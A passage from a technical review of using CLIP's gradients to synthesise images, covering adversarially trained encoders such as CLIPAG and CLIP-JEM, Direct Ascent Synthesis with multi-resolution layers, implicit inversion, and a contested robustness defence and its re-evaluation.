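E[ max L(x + δ, y) ], with the maximum taken over every allowed change δ.

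Here x is an image, y its correct label and L the loss. A common rule allows any change δ whose length ‖δ‖ is at most ε. Each training step runs as follows.

1. The program takes a batch of labelled images.
2. It changes the pixels of each image along the gradient that raises the loss, usually in several small moves. If the total change becomes longer than ε, the program shrinks it back to that length.
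3. It updates the model's weights so that the altered images are more likely to get their correct labels.
4. It takes a new batch and attacks the updated model.

The second step optimises the image directly, with a tight limit on how much it can change. If a faint pattern can change the model's output, this step will probably find it, and the third step then makes the model less sensitive to that pattern.

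### Gradients that people can recognise

CLIP classified Fort's altered aeroplane as a frog, though it still looked like an aeroplane. Following an adversarially trained classifier's gradient towards "frog" instead tends to add visible frog features to the image. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) credit Tsipras and colleagues with first observing this, and Kaur, Cohen and Lipton with the name "perceptually aligned gradients".

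Santurkar and colleagues used the effect to generate images with a single adversarially trained classifier. They started from random blurs with roughly the colours of the target ImageNet category and followed the gradient towards that category. The images had an Inception Score of 259, better than BigGAN's 233, but an FID of 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. The researchers attribute the mismatch to their samples being "essentially adversarial examples", which make other classifiers confident too and so raise the Inception Score. The classifier was only 45% accurate, so a model evidently doesn't need to be especially good at recognition to guide image generation.

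Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation based on the manifold of realistic images. Let g be the gradient of the model's output at a real image, and g_off the part of it that points away from the manifold. Adding a small random change u alters the output by about g · u. If the noise has variance σ² in each direction, the mean squared change in the output is σ²‖g‖² for all the noise and σ²‖g_off‖² for the part that points off the manifold. The ratio of the two is

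‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖².

A model that barely responds to off-manifold noise therefore has a gradient that lies mostly along the manifold. If such noise causes 1% of the squared change, g_off is a tenth as long as the full gradient. The equivalence is exact only as the noise shrinks to zero.

Adversarial training discourages sensitivity in every direction, but Srinivas and colleagues explain why the model stays sensitive to meaningful ones. It must also classify real images correctly, so it has to keep responding to the differences between them, while nothing rewards a response to other changes. The researchers also describe a regime of excessive robustness, so a larger ε is not always better.

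### How Ganz and Elad retrained CLIP

CLIP trains on captions instead of labels, so the attack changes each image to weaken its match with its caption, and the training update then restores the match. Ganz and Elad trained only the image encoder, which has 88 million parameters. Keeping the text encoder fixed halved the number of parameters to train and helped preserve what CLIP had already learned.

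The retraining started from a ViT-B/32 model that the OpenCLIP project had trained on LAION-2B. It used captioned images from SBU, CC3M, CC12M and LAION-400M. According to the main text, each collection contributed about equally, but the appendix describes using the first three in full and 4% of LAION-400M. Going by the collections' names and sizes, that would be roughly 1, 3, 12 and 16 million pairs.

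The attack took five steps and limited the change to a length of ε = 1.5, for pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image, alters each value by 1.5/√150,528 ≈ 0.0039, or about one of the 256 brightness levels. Ganz and Elad chose such a small bound because they wanted meaningful gradients rather than strong protection, and they expected a larger bound to damage CLIP's general abilities. *MAGIC* (2022) similarly reports that an ordinary classifier trained with a low bound kept high accuracy and could still guide image synthesis.

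Ganz and Elad do not report how much accuracy CLIPAG lost. The closest measurement comes from Croce and colleagues, who retrained the same OpenCLIP model with two methods. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 66.1% to 55.4% and 58.3%, respectively, and its average accuracy on 13 other image datasets fell from 70.4% to 53.8% and 46.8%. CLIPAG may have lost less, because Croce and colleagues allowed changes of four brightness levels per value and trained only on ImageNet photographs.

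### The new encoder in existing systems

In the simplest test, Ganz and Elad replaced CLIP with CLIPAG in CLIPDraw, changed nothing else in the program, and made drawings for 100 prompts written by ChatGPT. They then used two held-out CLIP models to match each drawing to one of the 100 prompts, a task where random guessing would be right 1% of the time. A third model, fitted to human ratings of photographs, scored the drawings' appearance from 1 to 10.

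| Encoder | Augmented views | Right prompt, ConvNeXt judge | Right prompt, ViT-H/14 judge | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 2% | 1% | 3.70 |
| CLIPAG | No | 19% | 32% | 3.98 |
| CLIP | Yes | 31% | 70% | 4.14 |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 52% | 72% | 4.31 |

In the first row, neither judge did noticeably better than chance, which fits Frans and colleagues' remark that drawings made without augmentation were nonsense to people. CLIPAG alone improved the results considerably, but augmentation alone did better on all three measures. The benefit of adding CLIPAG to augmentation is less clear. It was 21 percentage points under one judge and 2 points, or only two drawings, under the other.

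Training data may also have influenced the last comparison. Both judges were trained on LAION images, as was CLIPAG, whereas CLIPDraw's code uses OpenAI's CLIP. If Ganz and Elad kept OpenAI's CLIP in the baseline, some of CLIPAG's advantage could come from sharing training data with the judges. The OpenCLIP model they started from would be a fairer baseline.

The gain was smaller in VQGAN+CLIP, where the average CLIP score for 100 MS COCO captions, measured with ViT-H/14, rose from 0.334 to 0.343. Ganz and Elad also tried CLIPAG in CLIPStyler, which restyles a photograph to fit a text and normally trains a small network for each picture. Without that network, ordinary CLIP failed to produce the style, while CLIPAG gave much better results, though the evidence is a set of examples.

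### Pictures from free pixels

Ganz and Elad then removed the generator and the strokes. Their program generates many random arrangements of coloured blobs and starts from the one that best matches the prompt under CLIP. It then optimises the pixels for 1,000 steps. At each step, it crops and augments several copies of the image and follows the gradient of their CLIPAG scores. It doesn't use the smoothness penalties of many earlier programs. Random noise also worked as a starting point.

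On the same 100 captions, the pixel method reached an average score of 0.368, above both versions of VQGAN+CLIP. In a larger test on 30,000 images generated from COCO captions, its Inception Score was 18.7, slightly above the 17.9 of OpenAI's first DALL-E, but its FID was 42.3, compared with 27.5 for DALL-E and 12.2 for GLIDE. Santurkar and colleagues had also found a good Inception Score with a poor FID, and their explanation may apply here too. Ganz and Elad suggest another cause, that CLIPAG tends to produce colourful, cartoonish pictures, unlike the photographs in COCO.

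Images made with CLIPAG also contain words from the prompt, including "fiesta", "town" and "tower". Adversarial training with a small bound has no obvious way to prevent this, because adding a legible word is a large, visible change to the image.

The paper shows that a robust encoder and augmented views are together enough to make recognisable pictures from free pixels. It does not show whether both are necessary, because it includes no results for CLIPAG without the views or for ordinary CLIP with them. Frans and colleagues had got only textures from ordinary CLIP with free pixels and eight views, but they used fewer steps and different augmentations, so the change of encoder may not explain the whole difference.

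### The missing test

A year later, Ganz and Elad ran half of that comparison in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024). They retrained a larger, convolutional CLIP with the CLIPAG method, doubling ε to 3, and used it on COCO captions with and without augmented views. They also introduced a successor, CLIP-JEM, which needs no augmentation. The CLIP scores in the table come from an ordinary ViT-B/32 model.

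| Encoder | Augmented views | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG | No | 82.0 | 0.303 |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 47.6 | 0.334 |
| CLIP-JEM | No | 26.7 | 0.317 |

The pixel method therefore depended substantially on augmentation, as CLIPDraw had. Ganz and Elad now call CLIPAG "heavily reliant on multiview augmentation" and conclude that its gradient from a single view is not informative enough to produce realistic images.

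The earlier split of each view's gradient into visible content and a meaningless residual suggests why the two safeguards work well together. A robust encoder should shrink the whole residual, including the part shared across views, which averaging does not remove. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured CLIPAG's residuals.

### From small changes to whole pictures

Adversarial training constrains a model's behaviour near real images, but synthesis starts far from them. Croce and colleagues let their program move a grey image by a distance of up to 100, 67 times CLIPAG's original bound. Robust models can also be fooled over such distances. When Croce and colleagues tested how well models judge image similarity, a robust model's accuracy under attack fell to zero once the attacker could make large enough changes.

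Meaningless images with high scores therefore probably still exist for CLIPAG. The training seems to help because following the gradient leads to them less readily. This effect also seems to carry over to grey or noisy images, which the training never included. The manifold argument does not guarantee that carry-over, since it concerns very small changes to real images.

The attack in CLIPAG's training also works in the opposite direction from synthesis, starting with a real image and making it match its caption less well. This trains the model not to give good images low scores, whereas an adversarial texture is a meaningless image with a high score. Because the loss compares every image with all the captions in a batch, the attack may also raise a real image's score for a wrong caption, but it never starts from noise.

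CLIP-JEM deals with this directly. During training, Ganz and Elad start from random noise and follow the model's gradient towards a caption for 50 steps. They then train the encoder to give the resulting image a low score for that caption and the real image a high one. This gives the encoder examples of optimised images that deserve low scores, which CLIP's original training lacked. They also keep the adversarial training.

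FID fell from 82.0 to 26.7 with the same architecture and no augmentation, which is good evidence that these examples matter. In a brief visual comparison, the new loss alone produced nothing meaningful, adversarial training alone produced meaningful but unrealistic pictures, and the two together worked best. CLIP-JEM also did better with a convolutional encoder (FID 34.8) than with a ViT-B/32 of about the same size (68.3), whose pictures showed a grid from its patches. CLIP-JEM's images for any one prompt look much alike.

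CLIP-JEM improved other kinds of synthesis as well. It steered an unconditional ImageNet diffusion model towards text prompts in 25 steps. In CLIPDraw and VQGAN+CLIP, it produced results without augmentation that were comparable to those of ordinary CLIP with augmentation. These comparisons rest on examples, but they agree with *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), which found that guiding a diffusion model with a robust classifier produced better images than using an ordinary classifier.

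### Independent tests in 2025

Croce and colleagues confirmed the main result with their own robust CLIP models. They started from a nearly uniform grey image and optimised its pixels to match a text prompt for 500 steps, without augmentation. Ordinary CLIP mostly produced noise, while the robust models produced recognisable subjects, including famous people and paintings.

They then repeated the test with 32 augmented views per step. This time ordinary CLIP also produced recognisable images, although those from the robust models were clearly better and had much less fine noise. The CLIPAG paper lacked this comparison with ordinary CLIP. The results suggest that either a robust model or augmented views can be enough for a recognisable picture, and that using both gives the best one. The evidence is a figure of examples, and the runs with augmented views also used a different optimiser and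 twice as many steps.

In a related experiment, the team tried to reconstruct 100 photographs from their CLIP vectors and compared the results with the originals using DINO, a vision model that has no text encoder and was not used in the optimisation. Images produced with ordinary CLIP had an average similarity to the originals of 0.99 when measured by that same model, but only 0.07 when measured by DINO. Images from the two robust models scored 0.43 and 0.49 under DINO, which means that much more of the similarity they gained through optimisation carried over to a different kind of model.

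Reconstructions from photographs looked more realistic than pictures made from text. Croce and colleagues suspect that the modality gap between images and texts is the cause. Retraining the image encoder to resist small changes does not necessarily close that gap, so optimising an image toward a text's vector may still push it out of the region where real images lie.

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, applied adversarial training to CLIP's text encoder instead, to protect systems such as text-to-image diffusion models from small malicious changes to the prompt. They also found that a robust text encoder makes it easier to recover a text from its vector by direct optimisation, much as a robust image encoder does for pictures.

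## Direct Ascent Synthesis: recognisable images from ordinary CLIP without a generator

CLIPAG produced recognisable pictures by optimising pixels directly, but only after Ganz and Elad had retrained CLIP's image encoder. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, used unmodified CLIP models and no trained generator. They changed only what the optimiser adjusts, replacing the single pixel grid with many grids of colour values, from very coarse to full resolution, which it optimises together and adds up to make the picture. Fort had shown in January 2021 how easily small pixel changes fool CLIP, and the newer method is much the same attack, applied to these grids instead of directly to the pixels.

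### An image as a sum of layers

The program writes the picture x as

x = x₀ + Σᵣ rescale(Pᵣ).

Here x₀ is a plain grey image, Pᵣ is a layer of r × r colour values, and "rescale" enlarges the layer to the size of the picture. For a picture 224 pixels wide, r can take every value from 1 to 224. The 1 × 1 layer changes the colour of the whole picture, and the 224 × 224 layer is an ordinary grid of free pixels.

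Fort and Whitaker run 100 steps with three CLIP models. At each step they make 32 views, shift each one by up to 56 pixels (a quarter of the picture's width), and add random noise.

Unlike strokes and VQGAN's codebook, which rule out most meaningless images, the layers rule out no images at all, because the finest layer can produce any picture on its own. They also give the optimiser more numbers to adjust. A full set of 224 layers has about 11.3 million, 75 times the 150,528 values it would adjust if it optimised the pixels directly. If the layers help, they must do so by changing which images the optimiser reaches first.

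### Why large shapes get most of each step

A cell in a coarse layer covers many pixels, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients of those pixels. When the program changes the cell, all of those pixels change together.

A row of four pixels might have gradients 4, −2, 4 and −2, where a positive number means that brightening the pixel would raise the score. This gradient is the sum of an overall brightening of 1 and an alternating pattern of strength 3. The table shows one step with a learning rate of 1.

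| Layer | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four cells (free pixels) | 4 | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| Two cells | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One cell | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of the three layers | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

With free pixels alone, the alternating pattern has a strength of 3 and the brightening has a strength of 1. Adding the other two layers raises the brightening to 7 but leaves the pattern at 3, because the pattern's increases and decreases cancel within each coarse cell.

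The effect is larger in two dimensions. A cell covering k × k pixels sums k² gradients, so its layer multiplies any change those pixels share by k². In the 8 × 8 layer of a 224 × 224 image, k is 28 and the factor is 784.

A layer can show a pattern that repeats f times across the picture only if it has at least 2f cells per side. Let R be the width of the picture. Adding the factors (R/r)² for every layer from r = 2f to r = R gives

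gain(f) ≈ R² · (1/(2f) − 1/R).

For coarse patterns, the gain is close to R²/(2f), so it is roughly inversely proportional to the frequency. A pattern that repeats twice across the picture has about 12 times the gain of one that repeats 20 times.

This calculation assumes plain gradient steps. Adam, the optimiser in many CLIP programs, evens out the step sizes, so coarse cells lose much of the advantage of their larger gradients. However, changes shared by many layers still add up.

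The layers favour large shapes over fine ones, whether or not the shapes are meaningful. Random shifts also discourage fine texture, because they move narrow stripes by more than their own width but barely affect large shapes.

### Adding the safeguards one at a time

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) had already used the same sum of layers with CLIP in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a paper mainly about protecting classifiers. They optimised an image for the prompt "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed" and added the safeguards one at a time.

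| What the run used | Result |
|---|---|
| Free pixels only | Noise |
| Free pixels and added noise | A hint of structure, still mostly noise |
| Free pixels, added noise and random shifts | Recognisable shapes of Cambridge buildings |
| All resolutions, added noise and random shifts | A fully recognisable picture |

Noise and shifts were therefore enough to make the buildings appear, and the layers improved them. This agrees with Croce and colleagues' results for ordinary CLIP with augmented views, though CLIPDraw's pixel version, which added no noise, had produced only textures.

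The sequence uses one prompt and has no picture made with layers alone, so it doesn't show what they can do without shifts or noise. The later ablation by Fort and Whitaker also gives only pictures, without scores.

The 2024 paper also applies the layers to ordinary classifiers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan made images for ImageNet categories in 50 steps, using seven classifiers at once, with noise of 0.6 and shifts of up to 5 pixels. GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced, which weren't used in the optimisation, identified the subject in all eight images tested. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on anything peculiar to CLIP, though eight images is a small sample.

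### Measured against free pixels and a small network

D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026) reported the scores in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, a paper on a competing method. They generated images for 10,000 MS COCO captions and compared their system with Direct Ascent Synthesis and with the free-pixel program from *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, which uses augmentations and extra penalties on the image.

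| What the program optimised | CLIP models | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free pixels | 1 | 140.1 | 0.614 | 4.8 |
| Layers (Direct Ascent Synthesis) | 1 | 161.8 | 0.227 | 5.7 |
| Layers (Direct Ascent Synthesis) | 3 | 121.6 | 0.369 | 8.4 |
| A small network, without photographs | 1 | 92.7 | 0.469 | 9.5 |
| A small network, with help from photographs | 1 | 72.5 | 0.386 | 9.5 |

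The free-pixel images have by far the highest CLIP score, about twice the threshold dataset builders use to accept real image-text pairs, but the lowest Inception Score. D'Orazio and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the target vector.

With one CLIP model, the layers did not clearly beat free pixels. Their Inception Score was slightly higher, but their FID was worse. FID may undervalue pictures that are recognisable but unlike photographs, and a competitor may not have found the best settings for the method. The CLIP score of 0.227 is oddly low for a program that maximises it. The same setup reached 0.381 on Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs, so 0.227 may be an error.

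Using three models instead of one lowered the FID from 161.8 to 121.6 on COCO and from 220.5 to 161.1 on Flickr30k. FlexIT had also improved a great deal with additional networks. Some of the quality of Fort and Whitaker's examples probably comes from the three models they combined.

### Implicit inversion

D'Orazio and colleagues first posted their method in May 2025, three months after Direct Ascent Synthesis. They optimise an implicit neural representation, a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. No weight in the network corresponds to just one pixel. In the type they chose, early layers hold mostly coarse patterns and later layers finer ones. They give the early layers the highest learning rate at first, then shift the highest rate to the later layers, so colours and shapes form before texture.

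The full version also draws on captioned photographs from LAION in three ways:

- It starts from a blurred photograph whose caption resembles the prompt. The team fits the network to this photograph in a way that makes small changes to its weights less damaging.
- It corrects for the modality gap between CLIP's image and text vectors. The program finds the captions nearest to the prompt and the rotation that best maps their vectors onto those of their images, then applies the same rotation to the prompt's vector.
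- It adds a loss that pulls the result towards the vectors of similar photographs.

The program finds the rotation by minimising ‖R·E_T − E_I‖ over all matrices R with RᵀR = I, where E_T holds the caption vectors and E_I the image vectors. The condition RᵀR = I preserves lengths and angles, so the caption vectors stay as similar to one another as they were before.

The FID of 72.5 therefore doesn't come from CLIP alone. The plain version starts from random weights and omits all three uses of photographs, yet its FID of 92.7 is better than that of Direct Ascent Synthesis with three models. This is stronger evidence for the value of the coordinates than the comparison between layers and free pixels.

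In a smaller test on 1,000 captions, several safeguards lowered the CLIP score but improved the images. Fitting the starting network without protection against weight changes raised the score from 0.388 to 0.430 but worsened the FID from 107.1 to 121.0. Removing the coarse-to-fine schedule had the largest effect. It gave an FID of 185.1, and stripes appeared almost at once.

A row labelled as lacking both the schedule and the rotation is hard to reconcile with this, because its FID of 111.3 is nearly as good as the full method's. The text describes that run as lacking only the rotation, so the label is probably wrong. If the label is right, the schedule matters much less than the other row suggests.

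### The spectrum of natural images

Fort and Whitaker report that their images have roughly the power spectrum of natural images. A power spectrum describes how strongly an image varies at each frequency, from broad gradients to pixel-sized detail. In photographs, power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency. Ordinary adversarial noise has much more of its power at high frequencies.

In a 224-pixel image of white noise, which has equal power at every frequency, about three quarters of the power lies in the finest octave, with patterns that repeat 56 to 112 times across the picture. With a 1/f² spectrum, every octave holds about the same power, so the finest holds only about a seventh. Fine-grained noise therefore doesn't dominate an image with this kind of spectrum.

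A 1/f² spectrum doesn't show that an image has meaningful content. Random noise with this spectrum looks like clouds. Randomly shifting the waves that make up a photograph, while keeping their strengths, preserves its spectrum but destroys the subject. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Noise Pretraining for Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) likewise treats the spectrum as a simple statistic of natural images, separate from the higher-level features of a particular dataset.

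The layers could also produce this spectrum by themselves. The gain calculated above falls roughly as 1/f, so if CLIP's gradient were white noise, a plain gradient step would add a pattern whose amplitude falls as 1/f and whose power falls as 1/f².

In the 2024 paper, Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that the values in each layer fall approximately as 1/r, which fits this explanation. A coarse cell adds up (R/r)² pixel gradients. If these are unrelated, their sum typically grows as R/r, which gives the observed 1/r. If they were all the same, the sum would grow as (R/r)² and the values would fall as 1/r². CLIP's real gradient is not white noise, since the pictures are recognisable, but neither measurement can distinguish the two.

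### Coordinates and generators in 2021 and 2022

Artists had tools of this kind at the time. Aphantasia, for example, could optimise frequencies or wavelets instead of pixels under CLIP's guidance. Its repository dates from 28 February 2021, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Whitaker's library, *ImStack*, represents an image as a stack of layers, by default starting at 32 × 32 and doubling in size with each layer. According to its documentation, optimising pixels is often slow and gives noisy results because each pixel affects so little of the image. A demonstration with CLIP, johnowhitaker (2022), *CLIPRGB-ImStack*, went online in March 2022.

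Judging by the layers, a generator such as VQGAN helped in two ways: it gave each adjustable number influence over a whole area, and it supplied patches that looked like parts of photographs. Layers can also spread each number's influence over an area, without any training. But they contain nothing learned from photographs, so any resemblance to photographs has to come from CLIP's gradient. In February 2025, the developer of one version of Direct Ascent Synthesis, listed by Ecosyste.ms, described it as "Like a CLIP + VQGAN. Except without a VQGAN."

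A reader had made the same comparison in an August 2024 comment on *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2024), Fort's post announcing the earlier paper. The reader considered the two methods nearly identical, apart from VQGAN's latent code. Both raise the cosine similarity to a fixed text vector and average over random augmentations.

The commenter also likened VQGAN+CLIP's penalty on the latent code to the limit on pixel changes in an adversarial attack. If a code z minimises the loss plus α‖z‖², no code of the same or smaller length can have a lower loss, so the penalty amounts to a limit on the code's length. However, this does not directly limit the change in pixels, and Crowson and colleagues weakened the penalty during the run.

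The comment describes "cutouts" as blacking out everything except a random rectangle. The notebooks' code instead crops the rectangle and resizes it, as Sloan found, and *CLIP-Guided Image Synthesis*, a guide to VQGAN+CLIP, also describes averaging over crops. The difference affects the commenter's suggestion that cutouts encourage large-scale structure, because blacking out the surroundings leaves every detail the same size, whereas resizing changes its scale. Stripes 10 pixels wide stay that width in a 224-pixel crop but shrink to about 4 pixels when the crop covers a 512-pixel picture. A picture needs structure at more than one scale to score well in both crops, so the code supports the comparison with layers better than the comment's description does.

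### A defence that did not hold

The defence in the 2024 paper splits an image into multiple resolutions, whereas Direct Ascent Synthesis builds an image from them. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a classifier to receive four copies of each image at once, reduced to 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels and enlarged again, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. They combined predictions from many of its internal layers using a rule called CrossMax, designed to stop any single fooled layer from deciding the result. They reported about 72% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

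They also found that following this classifier's gradient from a grey image produced recognisable subjects. They took this as support for the hypothesis that a model is hard to attack if attacks on it look meaningful to people.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and attacked it on 100 test images from each dataset.

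| Attack, each of the last three adding to the one before | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, a standard test | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| 500 ordinary gradient steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

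The standard test had missed useful gradients because the defence's use of CrossMax and random changes made the loss so uneven that its local slope was a poor guide to nearby adversarial examples. Averaging over random draws, which Athalye and colleagues had used for their printed turtle, smoothed out much of this unevenness.

These results correct an earlier version of the evaluation, which reported accuracy near zero because of a bug. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traces the bug to the limit on pixel changes. Each round of the attack measured the limit from the already altered image, so the total change could reach 160/255. With the proper limit and a larger model, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100.

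Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. Given only two selected images and a short list of classes, a lecture audience labelled an altered image of a house as a road and an altered image of the sea as a mountain, as the classifier had. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own attacks looked meaningful.

The layers can be a weak defence and still help make good pictures. A classifier is secure only if no small change fools it, however hard that change is to find, whereas synthesis needs only one path from grey to a recognisable picture. Zhang and colleagues reject the claim of strong robustness but accept that the layers are useful for making images.

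Direct Ascent Synthesis does not make CLIP more secure. It leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, so an attacker can still optimise pixels directly. The layers can even help an attacker. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used them to alter a picture of Stephen Hawking so that commercial models, including GPT-4, identified it as a Rick Astley music video.

### Pictures that a model recognises and people may not

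Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, applied Direct Ascent Synthesis to Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that processes text and images. They took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at one of the model's layers, then optimised a 448-pixel image over 600 steps so that its vector at that layer pointed in a similar direction. GPT-5, which was not used in the optimisation, judged the images for over 100 concepts.

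When told the category, GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the images of animals and activities made from Gemma's first layer, and 70% of those of seasons. The result for seasons is less impressive because a random guess among four would be right a quarter of the time. Without the hint, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. It almost never recognised famous people or nationalities, even with the hint.

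Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 recognised many pictures that people would not easily recognise, so recognition by a held-out model is not enough to rule out an adversarial texture. Many pictures also spelled out the concept in writing, which the layers do nothing to discourage, though the team did not count how many did so.

The method failed in Gemma's middle layers, and a separate measurement suggests why. The team compared the vectors for "apple" and "orange" with those of 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. In roughly layers 15 to 22, both words were closer to the noise than to any of the photographs. InternVL 3 8B did not have this anomaly, and the method worked in its middle layers too. Optimising coarse and fine image layers together can steer a run towards pictures only if the scorer rates pictures above noise.
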